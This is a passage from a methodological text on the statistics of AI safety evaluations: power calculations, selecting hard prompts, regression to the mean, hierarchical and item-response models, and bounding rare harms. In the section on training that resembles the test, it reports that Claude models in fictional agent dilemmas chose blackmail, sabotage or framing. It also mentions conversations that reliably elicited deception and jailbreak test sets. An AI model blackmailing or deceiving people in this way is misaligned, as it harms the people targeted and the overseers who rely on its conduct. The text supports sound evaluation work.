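The accuracy of a power calculation depends on the rates used in it, which a pilot may estimate poorly. Suppose the untrained model gives 10 harmful responses on 500 pilot prompts. The estimated rate is 2.0%, but the exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.96% to 3.65%. If training removes a quarter of harmful responses, an unpaired test needs about 22,700 prompts per model at the lower rate and about 5,800 at the upper rate.

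The intra-prompt correlation is also uncertain, and a paired test needs many more prompts at a correlation of 0.1 than at 0.5. An evaluator who wants to be reasonably sure of 80% power should plan for a low starting rate and a low correlation rather than the pilot's best estimates. Alternatively, the evaluator can resample the pilot prompts with replacement many times, refit the rates to each sample and run the simulation with each fit to get a range of plausible values for the power.

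Miller recommends estimating the variance terms from earlier evaluations with many responses per prompt, and keeping prompt families whole when using only part of the data. Developers who test each new model on the same prompts may therefore not need a separate pilot. Small errors in these estimates may not matter. When Kotawala raised or lowered the correlation between models by 0.10, only 3 of the 40 comparisons switched between having enough questions and having too few.

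The evaluators should decide what size of gain would matter to them and calculate how many prompts are needed to detect it, rather than use the gain measured in the pilot. With 500 prompts per model, the standard error of an unpaired gain is about 0.83 percentage points, which is larger than the half-point gain. The pilot might easily show a gain of 1.5 points, and the formula would then give fewer than 1,000 prompts. It might also show no gain, in which case no number of prompts would be enough.

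### Power calculated from the observed gain

Some evaluators calculate power after the evaluation, treating the measured gain as the true gain. This adds no information beyond the P value. If *z* is the measured gain divided by its standard error, the calculated power is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z* − 1.96. A result with a P value of exactly 0.05 therefore has a calculated power of about 50%, and any less significant result has less, so reporting low power for a non-significant result only restates that it was not significant.

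Kotawala compared Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning with 10,042 questions. Gemma was correct on 295 questions that Llama got wrong, and Llama was correct on 249 that Gemma got wrong. McNemar's test gives a P value of 0.049, just below the 0.05 threshold. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take 20,255 questions, about twice as many as HellaSwag has. That estimate can help someone plan a new test, but for a single comparison it contains the same information as the P value, as Kotawala points out.

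*Capable but Careless* (2026) examines whether AI agents that operate computers disclose information inappropriately. It reports that, with 117 cases, its main comparison had 80% power to detect a difference of 11.7 percentage points in the disclosure rate. Readers can use this figure to judge which differences the study could have missed. The paper also reports more than 99.7% power for its four main comparisons at the differences it observed, but this is uninformative because differences that large guarantee high power.

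After a non-significant result, a confidence interval is more useful than a power calculation. *Phantom Gains* (2026) gives an example from tests of models trained on their own outputs. On ten harmful requests, the refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 percentage points, a difference of one request. The fall did not replicate on 50 requests with four responses each. The study reports only that any change was smaller than about 11 points, not that refusals were unaffected, so a change large enough to matter is still possible.

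### Evaluations that can detect a small change

Some developers now use enough prompts to measure changes of less than one percentage point. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 compares the model with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With the instructions Anthropic uses on claude.ai, the share of harmless responses rose by 0.91 points, from 98.29% (±0.11) to 99.20% (±0.07).

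The margins would require more than 10,000 independent responses per model, whether they are standard errors or 95% intervals. An unpaired comparison with these margins could detect a gain as small as about 0.2 points if they are 95% intervals, or 0.4 points if they are standard errors, so it could detect the half-point gain in the running example in either case. The true uncertainty is larger if some prompts are translations of one another and the margins do not allow for this, but the observed gain is about seven times the combined margin.

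The test was also large enough to detect a decline in safety. Without the claude.ai instructions, the harmful-output rate rose from 2.29% to 3.35% between the two models. Anthropic attributes the rise mainly to conversations about illegal drugs, in which advice on reducing harm sometimes included specific doses. A test with 1,000 prompts per model would probably have missed at least one of the two changes. Neither change measures the effect of safety training alone, because the models also differ in other ways.

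Anthropic's tests of longer conversations are much less precise than its tests of single requests. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it ran 98 test cases across ten risk areas, ten times each, and found no significant difference from Opus 4.5 in any area. On suicide and self-harm, the share of appropriate responses was 82% (±11) for the new model and 86% (±10) for the old one. Even if these margins are 95% intervals, an unpaired test would have 80% power only for a difference of about 21 points or more. For single requests that were harmless but sounded sensitive, the same system card reports that the refusal rate fell from 0.83% (±0.04) to 0.04% (±0.01), a change of less than one point that is far outside the margins.

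## Which prompts are in the test and which ones the training improves

The number of prompts needed to detect a safety gain depends on which prompts draw harmful responses. A test made up of prompts that often draw them can need less than a tenth as many, but it measures the gain only on prompts of that kind. It will also exaggerate the gain if the evaluators chose prompts that the model failed on before safety training and then count those same failures as its "before" score.

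### Testing only the hard prompts

Suppose that a tenth of all prompts draw a harmful response 20% of the time and the rest never do, so the average rate is 2.0%. If training removes a quarter of the harmful responses, the rate on the hard prompts falls from 20% to 15%. Detecting the improvement takes about 900 prompts per model if the test uses only hard prompts, compared with 10,800 if it samples from all prompts. Each hard prompt contributes about eight times as much variance, but the drop in the harmful-response rate is ten times as large, and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that drop.

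Even a paired test, which compares the models prompt by prompt, would still need about 9,100 prompts drawn from the whole population. About 910 of them would be hard, and the other 8,190 would add nothing to the comparison because neither model ever fails on them.

To estimate the effect on all prompts, the evaluators have to reweight the result. A fall of five percentage points on a tenth of prompts is a fall of half a point overall, provided that nothing changes on the other nine-tenths. The enriched test provides no evidence on whether that is true. If training raised the rate on the easy prompts from zero to 0.5%, for example by making the model misread ordinary questions, the overall rate would fall only from 2.0% to 1.95%. The evaluators can check for such a rise by also giving the trained model about 1,000 easy prompts, which would draw about five harmful responses at a rate of 0.5%.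 Even with these extra prompts, the test is much smaller than one with 10,800 prompts.

The calculation also requires a way to recognise hard prompts before the test, such as by their harm category or jailbreak type.

### Floor and ceiling effects

Prompts can also be too hard. Suppose that training lowers the odds of a harmful response (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) by a quarter on every prompt. The rate of harmful responses then changes most on prompts where it starts near 50%. It barely changes on prompts that almost never draw a harmful response (a floor effect) or almost always do (a ceiling effect). The table shows how many prompts per model an unpaired test would need if every prompt had the same starting rate.

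| Rate before training | Rate after training | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 11,100 |
| 20% | 15.8% | 1,300 |
| 50% | 42.9% | 760 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,100 |
| 98% | 97.4% | 8,500 |

Many public tests are now too easy for current models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a suite that scores dozens of language models on several sets of prompts. On three of the four sets that test refusals of harmful requests, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every prompt. Only the results on the fourth, HarmBench, where the pass rate was 67%, varied enough for a closer analysis.

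Developers replace tests when this happens. In an earlier system card, OpenAI wrote that its standard set of disallowed requests no longer usefully measured small changes in safety, and introduced a harder set based on production conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also retired two older tests of prompt injection. After switching tests, a developer has to run its earlier models on the new one.

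### Prompts chosen because the old model failed

A common way to build a hard test is to run the untrained model on many prompts and keep the ones that drew a harmful response. The untrained model's rate of harmful responses on these prompts is 100% by construction. If the evaluators ran the same model on them again, the rate would be *m* + ρ(1 − *m*), the formula given earlier for the chance of a second harmful response. With an average rate *m* of 2% and an intra-prompt correlation ρ of 0.5, that is 51%, so about half of the failures would disappear without any training.

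This is regression to the mean. Some of the chosen prompts nearly always draw harmful responses, but others rarely do and happened to draw one on the first run. The effect is larger when responses to the same prompt vary more. If the correlation between runs were 0.1, only 12% of the chosen prompts would draw harmful responses on the second run, compared with 90% if it were 0.9.

Suppose that training removes a quarter of the harmful responses on every prompt. The trained model's rate on the chosen prompts would then be about 38%. A developer who compared this with the original 100% would report that training had fixed 62% of the failures. The opposite error occurs with prompts that the untrained model passed. The untrained model would fail on about 1% of them if tested again, so an unchanged model would appear to have become less safe.

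In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two small open-weight models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a test organised around risk categories in regulations and company policies. Each model answered every prompt five times, and then another 150 times in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the overall unsafe rate was almost the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%. But of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe response in the first run, 16% had at least one in the second. Of the 771 prompts with at least one unsafe response in the first run, seven had none in the second.

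The overall rate stays the same because the decrease on prompts that failed offsets the increase on the others. In the first run, the 771 failing prompts drew unsafe responses 55% of the time. A Beta-binomial model with the same overall rate and number of failing prompts has a correlation of about 0.63. It predicts that these prompts would draw unsafe responses about 50% of the time in a new run, while the rate on the others would rise from zero to 0.8%. It also predicts that 25% of all prompts would fail at least once in 150 responses, close to the 27% that Broadwater and Broadwater observed. Regression is mild here because the evaluators had five responses per prompt, sampled at a low temperature.

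### Selecting on one set of responses and measuring on another

Evaluators can fix this by using the first responses only to choose the prompts, then sampling new responses from both models. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the untrained model would score 51% and the trained model 38%, which correctly shows that training removed a quarter of the harmful responses. A paired test would need only about 170 of these prompts.

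However, finding 170 prompts on which the untrained model fails would take about 8,700 responses. Running the test brings the total to about 9,100, compared with 12,400 for a paired test on 6,200 randomly drawn prompts. The reduction is modest for one comparison but becomes large if the developer uses the set for several candidate versions of the training, since each further version adds only about 170 responses.

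Sampling fresh responses removes the regression to the mean, but the chosen prompts are still not typical. Prompts that often draw harmful responses are more likely to enter the set, so they count for more than they would in a random sample. If training eliminated harmful responses on exactly the prompts where the untrained model's rate was above one half, harmful responses would fall by about half in the whole population and by about three-quarters in the chosen set. The set also misses many of the trained model's harmful responses, about half of them in the running example, because they occur on prompts where the untrained model's single response was harmless. To estimate the overall rate, evaluators therefore also need a random sample of the prompts they left out, weighted to those prompts' true share of the population.

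Another way to find hard prompts is to predict them from their text. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the first-run results and used it to rank prompts from groups it had not seen. Among prompts with no failures in the first run, 41% of the top-ranked tenth later failed, compared with 16% overall. The ranking doesn't use a prompt's own responses, so chance variation in those responses can't affect whether the prompt is chosen. The top tenth contained only a quarter of these later failures, so a test built this way would miss most of them.

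Selection can distort a comparison even when evaluators sample new responses, if they built the test against only one of the models. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra consists of attacks that other models wrote to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says it expects the older models to score lower. An attack tuned to one model's weaknesses may fail on another model even if that model is no safer. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use in training, which guards against a score that reflects only familiar attacks, but these prompts were also aimed at earlier models. OpenAI also uses attackers that adjust to each model's responses over several turns.

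### A small gain on every prompt or a cure for some

Training can lower the average rate from 2.0% to 1.5% by cutting the rate on every prompt by a quarter, or by cutting it to zero on a random quarter of prompts and leaving the rest unchanged. If the evaluators sample one response per prompt from each model, a paired test needs about 6,200 prompts to detect either change. With ten responses per prompt, it needs about 790 prompts if the rate falls on every prompt and about 1,330 if it falls on only a quarter of them.

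A single response from each model cannot distinguish the two patterns. The probability that both models fail on the same randomly drawn prompt is 0.77% in either case, and so are the probabilities of the other outcomes. The variance is therefore the same, but it comes from different sources:

| Source of variance per prompt | Every rate cut by a quarter | A random quarter cured |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between prompts in the gain | 0.0006 | 0.0025 |
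| Randomness of the responses | 0.0191 | 0.0172 |
| Total with one response per prompt | 0.0197 | 0.0197 |
| Total with ten responses per prompt | 0.0025 | 0.0042 |

Repeating responses to each prompt shrinks only the second row, so the result for the partial cure still depends on how many cured prompts happen to be in the test. Even with unlimited responses, the partial cure would need about 790 prompts, four times as many as the even cut.

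The difference is larger when prompts are related. In the earlier example, each family has 25 prompts, and the outcomes of two prompts in a family have a correlation of 0.1. With one response per prompt, the test would need about 7,100 prompts for an even cut, but about 10,400 if training cured a quarter of the families and did not change the others. Such uneven improvement is plausible because a developer may add training data about one type of request and none about another.

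The pilot with repeated responses described earlier can show which pattern is closer to the truth.

### Differences in gain between contexts

A developer may want to know whether training works equally well in two contexts, such as English and other languages. If each makes up half of the test, the gain in each half has twice the variance of the average gain, because it is measured on half as many prompts. Subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again, so the difference has four times the variance of the average gain. Detecting a difference as large as the average gain therefore takes about four times as many prompts as detecting the average gain itself.

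In the running example, this could mean a gain of 0.75 percentage points in English and 0.25 in other languages. A paired test with 6,200 prompts has 80% power to detect the average gain of 0.5 points, but only about 29% power to detect the difference between the two gains. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 25,000 prompts, and a difference half as large would take about 100,000. The original 6,200 prompts are enough only if the whole gain is in one half of the prompts, which makes the difference twice the average.

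Evaluators sometimes make the mistake of testing each context separately and concluding that training worked in one and not in the other. Suppose the 6,200-prompt test shows a gain of 0.8 points in English and 0.2 in other languages. The P value is about 0.002 for the gain in English, about 0.43 for the gain in other languages, and 0.09 for the difference between them. These results are compatible with the same gain in both, and also with no gain in other languages.

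A significant average gain can even hide a decline in the most common context. In an earlier example, 80% of use was in an ordinary context with a harmful-output rate of 0.5%, and 20% was in a risky context with a rate of 8%. If training lowers the risky rate to 5% but raises the ordinary rate to 0.625%, the overall rate still falls from 2.0% to 1.5%. An unpaired test needs about 1,100 risky prompts per model to detect the improvement, but about 56,000 ordinary prompts per model to detect the decline, even though the decline affects 80% of use.

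### Hierarchical models

With many contexts, a separate estimate for each is noisy, while a single average conceals the differences. Mixed-effects models, also called multilevel or hierarchical models, are a compromise. They usually work with the logit, the logarithm of the odds. For prompt *i* in context *c*, a simple version is

logit P(harmful) = α + *a*<sub>c</sub> + *u*<sub>i</sub> + *T*(β + *b*<sub>c</sub>)

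*T* is 0 for the untrained model and 1 for the trained one. The terms *a*<sub>c</sub> and *u*<sub>i</sub> describe how risky the context and the prompt are. Both models share these terms, so the analysis is automatically paired. β is the average effect of training, and *b*<sub>c</sub> is the difference between the effect in context *c* and that average. The statistical model treats the *b*<sub>c</sub> as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its standard deviation from the data.

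The estimate for each context is then a weighted average of its own result and the overall result, a method called partial pooling. If the true gains vary between contexts with standard deviation τ, a context whose gain has standard error *s* gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + *s*²) on its own result. Suppose training lowers the harmful-output rate by 0.5 percentage points on average, τ is 0.3 points, and the rate in one context appears to have risen by 0.4 points. With about 550 prompts in that context, the standard error is 0.6 points and the context's own result gets a weight of 0.2. The estimated effect is then a 0.32-point drop in the rate, with a 12% chance that the context got worse. With 8,800 prompts, the weight is 0.8, and the same observed result gives an estimated rise of 0.22 points and a 95% chance that the context got worse.

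Partial pooling reduces the average error over all contexts. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) compared pairs of classification algorithms on many datasets and found that analysing the datasets jointly gave smaller errors than analysing each one separately. But if a context really did get worse, partial pooling also pulls its estimate towards the average, especially if the context has few prompts. Safety evaluators should therefore report the raw result for each context next to the pooled one.

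The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a framework for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes Bayesian multilevel models for evaluation results, and the accompanying software of the same name reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which expresses what the evaluators consider plausible before seeing the data, then uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution.

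In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two areas, which keeps the number of questions in each area from skewing the result. An estimate of harm in deployment still needs weights based on actual use.

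Luettgau and colleagues recommend these models for small datasets, including those with fewer than 20 results per group. This advice is harder to apply to rare harms. If the rate of harmful responses is 2%, a context with 20 responses has a 67% chance of containing no harmful ones, and its estimate will then come almost entirely from the other contexts and the prior. The priors in their example also suit accuracy better than harm. They centre on a rate of 50%, about 3.5 standard deviations from 2% on the logit scale. With these priors, the estimated rate for a single context with no harmful responses in 20 would be roughly 10%. Evaluators can avoid this by centring the prior on rates from earlier models.

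Their rule for comparing two models is also risky. They treat performance as equivalent if the narrower posterior interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model gives 2 harmful responses in 100 and another gives 500 in 10,000. The first interval runs from under 1% to about 6% and contains the second, so the models would count as equivalent even though their measured rates are 2% and 5%. The posterior distribution of the gain itself is a better basis for comparison. Corani and colleagues use such a distribution to calculate the probability that a difference is too small to matter in practice.

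*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the evalstats toolkit, uses frequentist rather than Bayesian methods, although it acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence for the Bayesian side. It also argues that the choice between the two matters far less than whether evaluators quantify uncertainty at all. For a large test with few contexts, the two approaches will usually give similar answers.

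### Odds ratios within prompts and on averages

Logistic models describe the effect of training as an odds ratio, the odds of a harmful response after training divided by the odds before. The β in the formula above gives the odds ratio on a given prompt. This ratio can differ greatly from the one calculated from the average rates of harmful responses before and after training, even if the odds ratio is the same on every prompt.

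Suppose that one prompt in fifty gets a harmful response 90% of the time and the rest get one about 0.2% of the time, so the average rate is 2.0%. Training then halves the odds of a harmful response on every prompt. On the dangerous prompts, the odds fall from 9 to 4.5, so the rate falls only from 90% to 82%. On the others, the rate halves. Because the dangerous prompts produce nine-tenths of the harmful responses, the average rate falls only to 1.74%. The odds ratio computed from the average rates is therefore 0.87, even though it is 0.5 on every prompt.

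A developer who uses such a model to report that safety training "halved the odds of harm" has in fact removed 13% of harmful responses. To reach 1.5%, training would have to cut the odds on every prompt by about 71%. Both odds ratios are correct, but the average determines how much harm people outside the laboratory experience. After fitting a logistic model, evaluators should use it to calculate each AI model's probability of harm on every prompt, average these probabilities over the intended population, and report the difference in percentage points.

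### When training resembles the test

Gains are often largest on prompts that resemble the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, with responses that avoided the harmful option, lowered this to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

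An unpaired test would need about 480 independent responses per model to detect the fall from 22% to 15%, and only about 44 to detect the fall to 3%. But in either case, training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. Training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice improved results on the three tests by as much, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

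The tests covered only three types of dilemma, so more prompts of the same types would not have exposed the problem. Kutasov and colleagues trace the original misbehaviour to a similar gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, which had been enough when the models were used for chat but did not prepare them to act as agents with tools.

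The same test later showed a floor effect. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero after training on similar dilemmas, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The blackmail test alone would have shown almost no difference between these two models.

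OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, measured how the effect of alignment midtraining faded with distance from the training data. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well and another on the same number about AI systems behaving badly. The documents came from the dataset that Tice, Radmard and colleagues published. A third copy was not trained on either set. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

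The three copies scored in the expected order on multiple-choice questions used to write the documents. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook. In conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on all but two tests. The copy trained on good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, and the copy trained on bad examples did better on questions involving difficult trade-offs for human well-being.

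Average scores on the tests of agents did not differ significantly. But the copy trained on good examples had the best score on two of the tests and the worst on another, so the average could hide real changes that cancel out. These differences could also be due to chance, because OpenAI trained only one model of each kind. One of the conversation tests was an enriched set, built from ChatGPT conversations that reliably led to deception when the researchers resampled the last reply. Requiring repeated failures limits regression to the mean. Under the Beta(0.02, 0.98) distribution, a prompt that failed ten times out of ten would fail on 91% of new responses, compared with 51% for a prompt chosen after a single failure.

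### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, offers a more systematic way to choose informative prompts. It treats each language model as a test-taker with an ability θ and each prompt as an item with a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. In the most common version, the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>)

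A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of responding safely. The discrimination determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. An item's information about θ is *a*²P(1 − P), which is largest when the model fails about half the time. Prompts near 50% needed the smallest test in the earlier table for the same reason.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. They fitted the items on three-quarters of the models and tried shortened tests on the rest. With an adaptive test, which chooses each item based on the model's earlier responses, about ten items were enough to rank models almost as the full tests did on HarmBench and two other benchmarks. The rank correlations were between 0.92 and 0.94,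 and the cost of testing fell by 97% to 99%.

The advantage over random selection shrinks as the test grows. With ten items, the error in the estimated score on those three benchmarks was 18% to 34% lower than with random selection. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

### Whether items that rank models can detect a training gain

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using short tests to compare safety training methods and to monitor a model during development. This is harder than ranking 192 models, many of which differ widely. Their fixed tests of 25 items estimated the full scores with a typical error of 4 to 7 percentage points. If each model's score had an error of 4.7 points and the two errors were unrelated, the smallest gain the test could detect with 80% power would be about 19 points. Giving both models the same items would cancel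 part of the error, but hardly enough to detect a gain of half a point.

The number of responses also limits what a test can detect. If training lowers the odds of harm by a quarter on every item, detecting the improvement requires about 760 responses per model, even for items with a starting rate of 50%. A test with ten items could detect only a fall from 50% to almost zero.

In their data, a test of 40 items could tell apart 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. Of the other 41 pairs, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same company. A model before and after safety training is more like those pairs than like two random models. Yet the two models in each of the 41 pairs gave different results on a median of 1,052 items across the full set of benchmarks, so two models can have the same estimated abilities and still behave differently on many prompts.

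The evidence is against a single scale of safety, so the items that rank models best may not be the best for measuring what training changes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to describe the eight benchmarks. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Training that only makes a model refuse more often would therefore improve its result on HarmBench and worsen its result on OR-Bench-Hard. Stewart and colleagues found several dimensions within HarmBench alone. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text predicted unseen results considerably better than any model with a single ability. If safety training improves only one of these abilities, items chosen to measure the others will miss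 the improvement.

Items selected for high discrimination also regress to the mean. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding prior distributions that shrink extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%. They also dropped items on which every model behaved the same way. This is sensible for ranking models, but a new form of training may change behaviour on those items, and they caution that their short tests may not stay informative for future models.

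A better way to choose prompts for detecting a training gain is by how much their outcomes changed in earlier rounds of training, relative to the noise in their responses. Developers can calculate this if they keep each model's results from before and after safety training. They would have to use some rounds to choose the prompts and other rounds to check them, and add a random sample of the remaining prompts to catch changes that no earlier round produced.

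## Rare harms and tests that find no failures

Some harms are so rare that a test of ordinary size finds few or none. The usual margin of error is unreliable for such small counts, and it shrinks to zero when there are no failures. Exact methods instead give an upper limit on the harmful-output rate, which is 0.57% after no failures in 520 prompts. That limit applies only to the model tested, so finding no failures after training is weak evidence of a safety gain unless the untrained model failed several times on the same test.

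### Why the normal approximation fails

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using this interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Its formula calculates the standard error from the measured failure rate, so a model with no failures gets a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. With one failure in 1,000 prompts, the interval runs from −0.10% to 0.30%, which includes impossible negative rates.

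Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The table shows that the interval does much worse when harm is rare, even with 1,000 independent prompts.

| True harmful-output rate | Expected harmful responses | How often the "95%" interval contains the true rate |
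|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 87% |
| 1.0% | 10 | 93% |
| 2.0% | 20 | 95% |

A test with 100,000 prompts and a hundredth of these rates would give almost the same percentages. For rare harms, evaluators should therefore use the normal approximation only when they expect about 20 or more harmful responses, however many prompts the test has. Bowyer and colleagues chose not to set a fixed cut-off because the right one depends on the test.

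*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) measures precision by the margin of error relative to the rate. For a rare harm, this relative margin is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of failures, or ±44% with 20 failures and ±20% with 100. At a rate of one in 10,000, collecting 100 failures takes about a million prompts.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval includes every rate compatible with the result, using the standard error each rate would imply. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. After *k* failures in *n* prompts, its limits come from a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution. They consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval needlessly wide.

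With no failures in 520 prompts, the upper ends of the three 95% intervals are 0.73%, 0.71% and 0.71%, so the choice among them hardly matters. But the uniform prior distorts the estimate of the rate itself, because it acts like adding one harmful and one harmless response to the data. The mean of the Beta distribution is then 1/522, or 0.19%. If the true rate were one in a million, this estimate would be almost 2,000 times too high.

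### The rule of three

If a model's harmful-output rate is *p*, the probability of no failures on *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. The 0.57% limit for 520 prompts comes from the exact formula. A two-sided interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 0.71%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at that end. The one-sided limit rises to about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it takes about three billion runs without a failure to show by sampling alone that a failure rate is below one in a billion.

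Kaur calls (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> the false-certification probability, since it is the chance that a model with an unacceptable failure rate *p* passes a test of *n* prompts without a failure. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass a 520-prompt test 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, or 299 if the unacceptable rate is 1%.

Requiring zero failures also rejects many acceptable models. A model with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass the 299-prompt test only 22% of the time. If the evaluators instead used 1,050 prompts and allowed up to five failures, that model would pass 57% of the time, while a model with a failure rate of 1% would still pass only about 5% of the time.

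The upper limit also depends on what the evaluators count. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms from an automated evaluator on 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under each operating condition gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 13.9% limit, which is below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance.

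### Bounding one rate and detecting a gain

If a trained model has no failures on 1,000 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.30%, whatever the untrained model did. To judge whether the training helped, we also need to know how often the untrained model failed on the same number of prompts.

If the trained model never fails, the untrained model must have failed at least six times for the difference to be significant under the exact coin-toss test described earlier. Three failures give a two-sided P value of only 0.25, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts from unpaired results, gives the same value. If neither model fails, the developer can put an upper limit on each model's failure rate but has no evidence that training reduced failures.

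For this reason, Kaur treats certification and comparison as separate tasks. A test of 299 prompts with no failures is enough to certify that a model's failure rate is below 1%, while detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model.

Bowyer and colleagues suggest comparing small counts by drawing many values from each model's Beta distribution and calculating how often one model's rate is lower. For three failures against none, the trained model has the lower rate with 94% probability. This looks much stronger than the P value of 0.25 largely because the P value is two-sided. Fisher's one-sided test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors, which gives 88%. Both analyses treat the two rates as unrelated before the test, so a developer who thought that the training might well have done nothing should be less confident than either figure suggests.

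### Kaur's limit on what a clean test can establish

Kaur asks how much a clean result should change someone's belief about a model. The argument has five steps:

1. There are two hypotheses. Under elevated risk, the model's harmful-output rate is *p*. Under acceptable risk, it is a fraction *r* of that, such as half.
2. A result changes the odds of elevated risk by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk. For no failures on *n* independent prompts, the ratio is [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]<sup>*n*</sup>.
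3. When *np* is small, both hypotheses predict a clean result, so the ratio is close to 1 and belief hardly changes.
4. A decision to release the model requires the odds to fall by some factor τ, which depends on the initial odds and on the cost of each mistake. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay and the initial odds are even, τ is 0.01.
5. The evaluators can afford at most *N* independent prompts.

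It follows that a clean result cannot provide the required evidence if *p* is below approximately

−ln τ / [*N*(1 − *r*)]

With 520 prompts, *p* = 1% and *r* = 0.5, a test that finds no failures lowers a 50% belief in elevated risk to about 7%. With *p* = 0.1%, it lowers the belief only to 44%. With 100,000 prompts and the same *r*, finding no failures halves the odds of elevated risk only if *p* is at least about one in 72,000, and cuts them a hundredfold only if *p* is at least about one in 11,000.

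A test can be evidence against elevated risk even if it finds a failure. With 520 prompts and *p* = 1%, a single failure lowers the odds of elevated risk about sevenfold, because we would expect about five failures if risk were elevated. With *p* = 0.1%, a single failure raises those odds by about half.

The conclusion does not depend much on comparing a rate with half that rate. Even if acceptable risk meant a rate of zero, the limit would fall only by half. Kaur's example budget of 100,000 responses is easier to dispute. Angell and colleagues sampled more than three million responses from each model, but to only 313 requests, so these were not independent trials.

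Kaur states the assumption of independent trials and says that adaptive attacks could move the limit. An expert who changes tactics after each response might succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts when *p* is 0.1%. These success rates are illustrative, and the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert tries. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, evaluators have to run the same attack on a model known to be unsafe. In a before-and-after comparison, they can use the untrained model if it still has the harmful behaviour.

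The formula also assumes that evaluators sample from the model itself, so it does not apply to methods that make harmful responses more common and then correct for this.

### How differences between prompts affect zero counts

Suppose a model's mean harmful-output rate is 0.5% and the intra-prompt correlation is 0.5. With one response to each of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, the probability of no failures is 0.995<sup>1,000</sup>, or 0.7%. Differences between prompts don't affect this probability when each prompt gets a single response, just as they don't affect the variance of an average in that case.

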